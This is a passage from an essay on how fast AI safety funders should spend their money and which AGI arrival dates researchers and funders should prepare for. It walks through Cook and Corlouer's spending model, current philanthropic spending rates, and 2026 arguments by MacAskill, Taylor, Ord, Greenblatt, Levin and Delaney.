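Suppose a funder has $100 million, which pays for 400 person-years of research now, as in the break-even calculation. If the funder instead invests the money at 8.5% a year for eighteen years, it grows to $434 million, enough for about 1,740 person-years at the same price. In the earlier example of a growing field, spending now adds 18% to the total work if AGI comes in two years. If AGI comes in twenty years, spending now adds 0.2%, or about 0.04% if five-sixths of the work is out of date by then. Saving adds nothing if AGI comes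 in two years and 0.93% if it comes in twenty.

If returns are logarithmic and the early case has a 10% chance:

- Spend now: 10% × 18% + 90% × 0.04% = 1.8%
- Save: 90% × 0.93% = 0.84%

Spending now is about twice as good as investing the money to spend later, and it remains better as long as the probability of early takeoff is at least 5%. If the investment earned 20% a year instead of 8.5%, the break-even probability would be 24%.

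### A model of research, influence and savings

A real funder can spend a little every year and adjust the pace. In October 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a model by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer that searches for the best spending schedule. It treats everyone who pays for work on AI risk as a single funder. Each year this funder spends some money on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Influence means control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws.

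In slightly simplified notation, the yearly changes are:

change in money = r × M − x − y

change in research = x^η × R^α + λ × R

change in influence = y^η × I^α × c + λ × I

- **M**, **R** and **I** are the funder's current stocks of money, research and influence.
- **x** and **y** are the year's spending on research and on influence.
- **r** is the growth rate of money, which starts at 20% a year and falls to 8.5%.
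- **c** is how much influence a given sum buys. It falls as more groups compete for developers' attention, from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02.

The other three terms have separate values for research and influence.

| Term | Research | Influence | Meaning of these values |
|---|---|---|---|
| η, diminishing returns | 0.3 | 0.2 | Doubling a year's spending adds 23% more research, or 15% more influence |
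| α, effect of the existing stock | 0 | 0.3 | Past research doesn't change the cost of more, but doubling influence makes further spending on it 23% more productive |
| λ, loss of value over time | −0.03 | −0.25 | Research loses half its value in 23 years, influence in under 3 |

With η at 0.3, spending $100 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as spending $1 billion in a single year. A funder who saves everything for the final year will get much less for the money.

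Research and influence together determine preparedness, S:

S = [γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ is how easily research and influence can replace each other. If ρ is 1, enough research can make up for having no influence. If ρ is strongly negative, the scarcer of the two limits progress. Cook and Corlouer set ρ to 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical, but that solving it in practice requires influencing developers.

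The chance of success, Q, is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l is the steepness of the curve. Finally, the funder tries to maximise:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d × t) dt

For each year in which AGI might arrive, this formula multiplies the probability of arrival, p(t), by the chance of success if it arrives that year, and adds up the results. The last factor discounts by 2% a year for other disasters that could make the work useless.

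For example, suppose AGI is equally likely to come in 2030 or 2040, and the current schedule gives a 20% chance of success if it comes in 2030 and 40% if it comes in 2040. Ignoring the discount, U is 30%. If moving some spending forward changes the two chances to 24% and 37%, U rises to 30.5%, so the funder should move it. A computer repeats such adjustments until none raises U, although it doesn't always find the best schedule.

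### The results in 2022

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their AI safety money each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. For Open Philanthropy, they divided the $80 million it spent on AI in 2021 by a sixth of the $17.8 billion it had available.

The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030. The number in brackets is the gain in U compared with spending 2% of the money on research and 2% on influence every year.

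| Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 25% | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium: 10% | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard: 4% | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% to 6.5% (+2%) |

The gains are relative, so a 39% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. In most cases, the best schedule splits the money roughly equally between research and influence.

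In the table, a harder problem calls for faster spending if the median date for AGI is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2050, presumably because the funder then has time to save up for the steep part of the success curve. The hard case with a 2030 median has the highest spending rate but only a 12% gain, because even the best schedule doesn't improve the odds much.

These results depend on about forty inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. Cook assumed a starting budget of $4 billion, based partly on Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, most of which disappeared when his company FTX collapsed a few weeks after publication. With half the starting money, U would be 31% lower. The best spending rate would probably be lower too, since a poorer funder does better by saving at first.

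A simulation added that November used ranges instead of single guesses for nearly all the inputs. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples, but I trust these figures more than the 35%, which requires confidence about both the arrival date and the difficulty.

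### When should a funder save despite a short median?

Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may still think that nothing affordable could make a difference by then. That person might save for the chance that AGI comes late, like the pessimist in the earlier section who plans for the few scenarios that people can still win. Cook and Corlouer find that this is only occasionally the best plan. It requires:

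- a very low chance of success now, which would rise steeply after an amount of preparation that is achievable within a few decades
- a low discount rate
- influence that either stays fairly cheap or isn't very important

In the example, the median date for AGI is 2030, the chance of success if AGI comes immediately is 0.1%, the discount rate is 0.5%, and research can largely replace influence. If the funder cannot reach the steep part of the curve this century, there is no reason to save for it, and spending at a steadier rate is better.

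Even with a 2050 median and medium difficulty, the funder should spend heavily now if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) gives a political example, arguing that a dollar in 2026 can achieve things that a dollar in 2028 can't, because candidates and the Trump administration are still forming their positions on AI.

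### What difference would a warning make?

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows that AGI is close and can spend some of the remaining money quickly.

| Warning | Share of money spent during it | Gain in U compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 10% | 36% |
| One year | 20% | 56% |

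They expected most of the money to stay unspent because selling investments and completing transactions takes time, and the funder might doubt that the alarm was real. They also assumed that doubling late research spending would produce only 3.5% more research, since perhaps only a few people inside the leading company would have the access needed to do anything useful.

Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning made it better to spend faster beforehand, possibly because it works like a larger budget, which makes it possible to get to the steep part of the success curve. So a likely warning is not a good reason to wait. A fast takeoff would probably shorten or eliminate the warning, and money saved for it would then do little good.

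### Why does a simpler model give a lower rate?

In a simpler model, a funder decides once per decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest at market returns. Nobody knows how much research AI safety needs or when AGI will arrive. If too little research has been done when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things.

This model also favours faster spending when timelines are shorter, but its rates are much lower:

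| Median arrival | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% |
| About 2050 | at most 3% a year, starting a few decades before the median |
| In 100 years | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The clearest reason for the gap is that the models value leftover money differently. In Cook and Corlouer's model, money the funder still has when AGI arrives is worth nothing, except for what the funder can spend because of a warning. In the simpler model, survival is valuable only because of the money the funder has left afterwards. An earlier draft of that model gave leftover money no value, and its best spending rates were much higher, reaching 100% of the budget in some decades.

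The simpler model also assumes that influence doesn't fade or become more expensive, so waiting has less of a downside. Cook and Corlouer's budget grows by 20% a year at first, far above normal market returns. When they lowered the growth rate, the best spending rate fell, though it stayed above the rate at which funders were spending.

When Cook and Corlouer tried stronger diminishing returns, the best spending rate went down, so diminishing returns don't belong on this list. This is surprising, because the simpler model lets a funder turn any sum into research instantly, which should make waiting safer. The rate falls because a dollar buys less at any date when returns diminish faster, which leaves the funder further from the steep part of the curve.

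Some of the gap may arise because the percentages are based on different totals. Cook and Corlouer's rates are shares of the money set aside for AI safety, while the simpler model's are shares of everything the funder owns. If a donor sets aside a third of their fortune for AI safety, spending 12% of that third is spending 4% of the fortune.

The simpler model gives very different results if the budget is people's time. Suppose the field has 1% of the workforce it needs, recruitment and training bring a 20% yearly return, and the median AGI date is 2050. Everyone should then work on growing the field until 2050, and about 30% of each decade's labour should go to research after that. This agrees with Ord's advice to grow first, but it would be disastrous if AGI came in 2028.

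### What does the 2022 model leave out?

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness, particularly for anyone with long timelines, is how it treats other people's research. In the model, preparedness comes only from the funder's own spending, although universities, companies and governments may do far more research. They suggest that this omission doesn't matter if others do little research, and that if others do a great deal, the funder's spending schedule makes no difference.

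The omission probably makes saving look too good in the trade-off between early and late AGI, because outsiders have much more time to add work if AGI arrives late.

The model also assumes that extra spending has the same diminishing returns in every year. In 2022, funders had too few people to assess grants and too few large projects worth supporting. Starting new organisations could allow them to spend more money well in later years. The model can't show the benefit of building up that capacity.

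The funder in the model also cannot delay AGI, however much influence it buys. Cook and Corlouer doubted that funders could cause enough delay to change the results when timelines are short. The forecast can also cause problems, because they fit a smooth curve that gives very little probability to the first few years. In a second version of the model, where the funder chooses when to use up people, skills and trust on urgent work, the most intense effort comes after the most likely date for AGI. A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's post found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. Cook and Corlouer attribute this to the movement still growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling. They add that giving real weight to AGI arriving in the next few years would raise the initial spending rate. Anyone who takes the November forecasts seriously would give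 those years that weight.

### How fast are funders spending now?

Much of the money for AI safety comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put their fortune at about $20 billion and their donations that year at more than $600 million, or about 3% of it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. That suggests a rate closer to 4% for the couple. Both rates cover giving to all causes, including malaria and farm animals.

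Spending on AI has risen much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025, and over $1 billion expected for 2026, with $352 million committed in August. About $1 billion of the 2026 AI grants should come from Good Ventures, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient.

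Comparing this with the 2022 model requires a guess about how much of the $20 billion is for AI safety.

| Share of the fortune for AI safety | Spending rate in 2026 |
|---|---|
| All of it | 5% |
| Half | 10% |
| One-sixth, as Cook and Corlouer assumed for Open Philanthropy | 30% |

The middle row is probably the closest. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year, so AI makes up about half of its giving.

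A rate of 10% is above the 4% to 8% from the simulation with uncertain inputs, but too low according to the single-guess results, at least for someone with a short median. Those results depend on the distance to the median, which was 8, 18 or 28 years in 2022. Ord's median of 2038 is now 12 years away, between the first two cases, which would mean spending 12% to 30% a year at medium difficulty. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is nearer than any case in the table. Under the simpler model, a donor who spends 5% of the whole fortune on AI is already at the upper limit.

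The 2022 complaint that funders were spending far too slowly no longer clearly applies to the largest funder. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with the philanthropy centre Stanford PACS, Tuna says she and Moskovitz are approaching "a spend-down rate", at which the money would eventually run out.

Spending growth varies among smaller funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projects that the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic will increase its spending from $30 million in 2025 to $100 million this year, while SFF, which the investor Jaan Tallinn funds, will stay near $30 million.

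Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster partly because of shorter timelines. It also expects a wave of new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough to use the new money well. Because hiring and planning take time, it considers money received today more valuable than money that arrives in two years. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and in one case Coefficient approved $10 million twelve days after the first conversation.

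### Should donors wait for the takeoff?

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks large donors should mostly invest now and give during the intelligence explosion. In a draft, he estimated that such a donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30% to 50% in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). Spread between August 2026, when the reply appeared, and the end of 2029, that is 9% to 15% a year, compared with 1.5% under MacAskill's estimate.

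According to the reply, AI investments could earn very high returns, but total philanthropic money will probably grow even faster, largely because many future donors already own shares in AI companies. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the potential new assets at perhaps $400 billion, most of which depends on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic. If donors gave away 10% a year, they would spend $40 billion annually. The article calls that rate plausible but both numbers highly uncertain. If even a twentieth of the $40 billion went to AI safety, it would double the combined total of what Coefficient's AI teams expect to commit this year and the roughly $1 billion already coming from other funders.

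The disagreement is partly about goals. A comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* points out that saving looks better to someone who cares more about steering the future towards the best possible outcome than about preventing catastrophe. That person might see more clearly what to do once the explosion has started. For someone mainly worried about an early catastrophe, saved money may come too late.

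The case for saving is stronger if money can buy research by AI systems during the takeoff. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment already cost far less per hour than the human researchers. But donors would need access to the best systems and would have to sell investments and choose projects within months. If they could spend only a tenth of their money in that time, as Cook and Corlouer guessed, $1 billion of savings would pay for $100 million of work.

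Donors can also compare a particular project with the return on their investments. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* gives an example with invented numbers, in which $1 for a favourite project today is worth as much as $1.70 for it in a year. Uncommitted money is more flexible, so $1.40 of it in a year is worth as much as the $1 today. In this example, the donor should wait only if the investment will probably return more than 40%. Shares in a leading AI company might return that much for a while, but they could also crash, and they would be least useful if AGI arrived before the donor sold them.

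For now, the largest funder, Coefficient, has more money than it can give away well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker would direct over $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. One reader doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some organisations want money from other funders, some wouldn't use more money well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and others are waiting for staff to assess them.

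If staff time limits how much a funder can spend, a higher spending target won't achieve much by itself. Coefficient Giving can use its staff time to expand existing organisations or to create new ones. Creating new ones takes more work per dollar at first but could absorb much larger sums in 2027 and 2028. In March it said it would put this longer-term growth ahead of a large increase in AI spending in 2026 if it had to choose. That choice is reasonable if AGI arrives in the 2030s. If AGI arrives in 2028, an organisation that reaches full size that year will have almost no time to work at that size, and grantmakers' time would be better spent on larger grants to existing teams.

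## Which timelines deserve the most effort now?

Like Coefficient Giving, researchers, students and officials face a choice between preparing for AGI in 2028 and preparing for it in the 2030s. Six people published advice on this choice in 2026. They agree on most of the considerations, including that early scenarios are neglected, but they weigh them differently and recommend preparing for dates from 2027 to 2045.

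### Is avoiding takeover worth more in some years than in others?

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue mainly that preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows, in a research note published by Forethought on 22 January, the earliest of these pieces. By contrast, Cotton-Barratt's models of AI-soon and AI-later treat success as equally valuable whenever it comes.

MacAskill and Taylor draw the expected value of the future as a rectangle. One side is the chance of avoiding takeover. The other is how good the future will be if people do avoid it, from 0 (no better than after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable). People can work on either side:

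- gain from work against takeover = fall in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover
- gain from work on a better future = rise in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI R&D. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely do it, and better software will drive most of the takeoff. Governments will hardly have adopted AI, and no binding international agreements will cover it.

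By the end of 2035, the leading AI developer will probably still be American, but it could be a different company or a government project. China also has a substantial chance of leading. Today's level of AI will have had about a decade to spread through the economy. By the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff will probably be slower, which might give people time to use a lot of human-level AI labour before much more capable AI exists.

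To estimate how good the future would be in each case, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the expected value comes from reaching a near-best future, and that this requires four things to go right. Each estimate in the table is conditional on no takeover and on everything in the rows above having gone right.

| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
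|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and can strike bargains with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
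| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

For 2045, Taylor's four figures multiply to about 0.157 and MacAskill's to 0.042, but Forethought printed 0.14 and 0.043.

MacAskill's estimates of the future's value are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks few people's values would lead to a near-best future. But the advice depends only on the ratio between each person's estimates for different dates, and those ratios are closer. The future is worth 1.29 times as much with AGI in 2035 as in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. So lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

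The two authors' printed ratios for 2035 against 2045 are 1.93 and 1.58, and the corrected ratios are about 1.75 and 1.62. The correction brings the ratios closer together, and 2035 remains the best year for both authors.

Both expect the value to peak in the middle partly because of who might seize power. In the 2027 case, Taylor gives China a 10% chance and the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate all other countries. She thinks a tiny group would end up in control about half the time if China won, and 22% of the time if the United States did. For later dates, she raises China's chance of winning and lowers the risk of an American coup, because a slower takeoff would give people more time to prevent one.

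- 2027: 10% × 50% + 85% × 22% = 24%
- 2035: 30% × 50% + 55% × 10% = 21%
- 2045: 50% × 50% + 35% × 7% = 27%

These give roughly the first row of her table, although she uses 25% for 2045.

Most of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Without them, the future would be worth only 4% more in 2035 on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. Both trust their numbers in these two rows least. Taylor calls hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last row. If Taylor raised her 2027 figures from 57% to 65% and from 50% to 57%, the gap would disappear.

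At first they thought the future would probably be most valuable if AGI came late, because an early arrival seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly after thinking about China's growing influence. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the most valuable case, and they consider the concept more important than the numbers.

The adjustment is also small compared with the estimates of neglect. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, using Ord's probabilities, AI-soon work was 4.3 times as valuable as AI-later work. Dividing by the unrounded ratios of 1.31 and 1.56 still leaves it 3.3 or 2.8 times as valuable, even if late AGI always arrives under conditions as good as those of 2035. A person who cares mainly about people alive today has even less reason to adjust, since the rows about values and reflection mostly concern the distant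 future.

### Why do MacAskill and Taylor give funders different advice?

For work against takeover, focusing on the 2027 case then makes sense for people who can lower the risk by at least 30% to 50% more in that case. MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately plausibly meet this condition, and advise them to focus on short timelines.

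MacAskill and Taylor aren't convinced that funders meet this condition. If AGI comes in 2027, there will be a shortage of skilled people, and a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. With more time, funders can build up organisations and train new researchers. A slower takeoff might also let them hire AI workers, which they could copy as often as they liked with no recruitment costs or loss of skill. So MacAskill and Taylor suggest that funders concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035.

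A third answer, for people who want to make the future better in ways beyond preventing takeover, is to prepare for AGI that arrives in ten years or more, perhaps around 2045. Their work is wasted if AI takes over, and MacAskill and Taylor think takeover is less likely if AGI comes late. In an example with invented numbers, humanity has a 60% chance of avoiding takeover if AGI comes in 2027 and an 80% chance if it comes in 2045, so the same improvement to the future is worth a third more in expectation in the 2045 case.

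That advantage would vanish if people could achieve only three-quarters as much in 2045, and the note gives a reason to think they might achieve less. Many people who worry about the long-term future now work at or alongside the leading AI companies, so even unusual concerns, such as the welfare of digital minds, are considered there. These people would have less access to a government project, and even less to one in China. But another twenty years would give them more resources and a much better understanding of what to do. Researchers have analysed dangers such as AI-enabled coups in depth only in the last few years. MacAskill and Taylor don't know which effect is larger, so they only tentatively recommend focusing on long timelines for this work.

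### How much does a slow project lose?

In his March essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates. He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge against early AGI by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant. He gives nearly the opposite advice to people who already work on AI safety, because he thinks they are hedging strongly and some may have started betting on an early arrival.

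Ord isn't sure of this, because it's hard to see everything the field is doing. One reader of the Forethought essay disagrees with him and thinks too many people are trying to make AI systems safe and too few are trying to delay AGI. The reader considers delay a better response to short timelines because safety researchers might not finish in time. The reader also sees a lot of research on AI's other problems that implicitly assumes AGI will come late, and has found almost no reports on how to solve those problems if it comes early.

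Both could be right, because researchers could talk constantly about 2028 and still choose projects that wouldn't help by then. To settle the matter, someone would have to record when each of the field's projects is likely to pay off, which Delaney also suggests doing.

Ord worries that the field undervalues projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD or rising through a government department. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he estimates that they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

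He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. Then he noticed that he gives transformative AI only about a 20% chance of arriving in that time, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, accounting for AI timelines will leave it as their best option about half the time.

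The 80% figure allows for the chance that the book comes too late, but not for the extra value of work that is ready early, while few other people are helping. Ord treats this as a separate consideration and says it is sometimes the larger of the two. The two can go into one formula. Suppose a quick project is useful whenever AGI comes, while a slow one is useful only if AGI takes more than five years. To be the better choice, the slow project must do this many times as much good when it does arrive in time:

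required multiple = [p × m + (1 − p)] / (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that AGI comes within five years, and m is the quick project's leverage in that case divided by its leverage if AGI comes later.

| Leverage if AGI comes within five years | Ord: p = 20% | Greenblatt: p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The same as later | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 times as high | 1.75 | 4 |
| 10 times as high | 3.5 | 11 |

The two forecasts are for different milestones, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much of the dispute comes from the forecasts used. Ord says it isn't unusual for a person's best option to be several times better than the next best. That advantage is often enough to justify a slow project on his forecast, but often not on Greenblatt's.

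Ord returned to the subject in an interview recorded in July and summarised in Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. But he objected to telling everyone to choose only projects that will produce results almost immediately. He said the chance that AI arrives first might reduce a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even half, but that this matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quicker one.

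A 100-fold gap would justify a slow project in every cell of the table, and a 10-fold gap would in all but one. But few people have such an option, and anyone who thinks they do has reason to doubt the estimate. Founders of successful organisations can see in hindsight that the multiple was huge, but at the start they had no more reason to hope for it than founders whose organisations failed.

Ord also expects some options to become available later. National or international projects might displace today's companies, and mass unemployment might make slowing AI a popular policy. He advises people preparing for long timelines to consider plans that wouldn't work today, to avoid tailoring their plans too closely to current politics and companies, and to spend less time on daily AI news.

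### Does work for early AGI carry over to later AGI?

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord's Forethought essay that he agreed with much of it but thought most people should focus on short timelines. He qualified "most people" in a footnote, where he says he means at least most of the labour supply once quality is taken into account. Apart from the neglect of short timelines and their probability, which he considers high enough, he gives three reasons for expecting more leverage there:

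- People can aim their work better, because less will have changed.
- Early AGI is more dangerous, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater.
- People think more clearly about concrete, nearby problems.

He acknowledges that the second reason depends on his views about risk. On the S-shaped curve, it holds only while success is more likely than not, because once the odds are worse than even, further danger lowers the value of extra work.

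Greenblatt also expects work on short timelines to be quite useful if AGI comes later, and to do little harm. In his experience, work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AGI comes early. This difference, if real, could favour work on short timelines even if leverage were the same at every date.

Suppose a project aimed at early AGI would be 60% as valuable as one aimed at late AGI if AGI comes late, and the late project would be only 20% as valuable as the early one if AGI comes early. The table shows how likely early AGI must be for the early project to be the better choice. It also covers the cases where neither kind of work carries over and where Greenblatt is wrong about which kind carries over better.

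| What carries over | Same leverage at both dates | Ten times the leverage if early |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 9% |
| 60% of early work, 20% of late work | 33% | 5% |
| 20% of early work, 60% of late work | 67% | 17% |

If early work has ten times the leverage, Greenblatt's 25% chance of full automation within two and a half years is high enough in every row. The question of what carries over matters most to people who doubt the difference is that large.

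The evidence on which timelines deserve the most effort is mixed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the concept of reward hacking both remained useful after the technology changed, and a method for monitoring AI systems would probably be useful at any date. MacAskill and Taylor add that direct work on short timelines builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AGI is late. Delaney argues that people who prepare for AGI in 2028 will have years to change their plans if it doesn't arrive then, while people who prepare for 2045 would have no time to do so if it arrived in 2028.

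Other work on short timelines could do harm if AGI comes late. A LessWrong commenter objected to Greenblatt's claim on the grounds that Anthropic and other companies argue that AGI could come soon, so they should be at the frontier to make it safe, and then they advance the frontier. Another commenter replied that AI companies exist to build AGI and would do so without this justification. Even if that is true, people still decide whether to work for these companies or fund them, and a belief in short timelines can influence that decision.

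Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that slow research is worth doing even if AGI comes soon. A reader who agrees points out that superintelligence could still be a long way off when an early form of AGI arrives. Making the early form safe wouldn't necessarily make superintelligence safe. A theory that needs fifteen years of work might then be useless for AGI in 2028 but essential for superintelligence. AIs doing research might also complete a half-finished theory, much as the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment built on methods that people had published.

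Some preparations for late AGI also have to start now. A funder who wants China to have an experienced AI safety field by 2040 can't wait until 2038 to start building it. So even people who accept Greenblatt's argument need to separate late-scenario work they can safely postpone, such as designing tests for systems nobody has built yet, from work that has to start early because it takes years to produce results.

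Greenblatt is most sympathetic to a different objection. If a large share of effort should go towards making the future better, not just preventing disaster, and if that work has more leverage when AGI comes late, then more people should prepare for late AGI. He doesn't accept either premise, but he is very uncertain about both. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively accept the second premise, so this is one of the few disagreements, besides when AGI will arrive, where either side could change the other's conclusions.

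### When will people make the decisions that matter?

In *Timelines to what?* (June 2026), Levin thinks people forecast the wrong thing. AGI forecasts estimate when AI will reach a certain capability, but people treat that date as a deadline for their own work. People have probably already made some important decisions about AI and will make others close to the arrival of dangerous systems. If humanity gets through that period, it will still have to decide how to use what it has built. Levin therefore asks how the importance of these decisions is spread over time, and adjusts for how much difference one person's work can make in each period.

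For importance, he uses figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. For leverage, he treats work before 2029 as three times as valuable as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 as a third as valuable.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
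| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The products add up to about 103, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. After the adjustment, the first period has the largest share instead of the last, but 56% still falls after 2028. Greenblatt's advice to focus on short timelines fits these figures if "short" means roughly the next six years, which account for 68%, but less well if it means the next two.

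Levin applies this to a person deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or start an entry-level policy job immediately. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

If they plan around a single date for transformative AI at the end of 2033, the two choices tie. The job gives seven years of work, and the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which also makes seven. Using the shares of decision importance instead, the degree comes out slightly ahead:

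- Job: 15 + 25 + 20 = 60
- Degree: 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63

Once leverage counts as well, the job wins easily:

- Job: 3 × 15 + 25 + 20 = 90
- Degree: 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63

The degree would have to double the person's yearly impact, instead of raising it by 40%, to be as good as the job.

Levin says the multipliers may well be totally wrong. He took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving (CG), a method he calls crude. He thinks the arguments for a larger difference in leverage are about as good as those for a smaller one. The next table shows how the results change with other multipliers.

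| Multiplier before 2029 | Multiplier after 2036 | Adjusted share before 2029 | Adjusted share after 2036 | Job or degree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 40% | degree, by 5% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 32% | 21% | job, by 19% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 44% | 13% | job, by 43% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 75% | 2% | job, by a factor of 3 |

The career decision is less sensitive to the multiplier than the shares are. The job is the better choice if the multiplier before 2029 exceeds 1.2, so Levin's guess could be far too high without changing the answer. But for a funder dividing a budget, the difference between 32% and 75% matters a great deal.

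The example favors the job by assuming that a new employee is as influential in the first two years as later. If a newcomer achieves only half as much before 2029, the job's total falls from 90 to 67.5, barely above the degree's 63. Levin notes that a degree is also fairly flexible, since it remains useful if AGI doesn't come before 2029. He thinks research designed for a late arrival is a worse bet, because it is less neglected and depends on guesses about what AI development will look like.

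Levin wrote before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic in November. If that finding doubled the importance of the years before 2029, to 30%, and reduced that of every later period proportionally, the job would score 67 and the degree 52, even with no difference in leverage.

His figures also bear on Ord's worry that the field is betting too heavily on early AGI. Levin isn't sure that the way the field now divides its effort is far from the adjusted shares in *Timelines to what?*. If they are close, a heavy emphasis on the next few years could be a reasonable response to leverage, though this depends on a multiplier he doesn't trust much.

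### Who should prepare for which dates?

Delaney weighs the considerations on both sides and finds the case for prioritizing shorter timelines a little stronger. Delaney therefore suggests that people should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance of AGI. Delaney admits that this is very simplistic and that people should in theory weigh their impact across all possible dates.

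The rule gives different dates for people with different forecasts. Interpolating between the points Greenblatt and Ord gave in the spring puts the 30th percentile at about spring 2029 for Greenblatt and about 2033 for Ord. A three-year research project would barely finish in time on Greenblatt's forecast, while Ord's leaves time to found an organisation. The rule also doesn't account for the size of the difference in leverage, though someone who thinks it is tenfold should aim earlier than someone who thinks it is twofold.

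Delaney argues that people who agree about when AGI will arrive should still prepare for different years. People at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company and a student both give early AGI a 30% chance. If AGI comes early, the engineer could lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points by improving how the company monitors its systems. The student, who has no access to those systems, could lower it by only 0.0005 points. If AGI comes late, each could lower the risk by 0.003 points with the right preparation.

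| | Value of preparing for early AGI | Value of preparing for late AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30% × 0.02 = 0.006 | 70% × 0.003 = 0.0021 |
| Student | 30% × 0.0005 = 0.00015 | 70% × 0.003 = 0.0021 |

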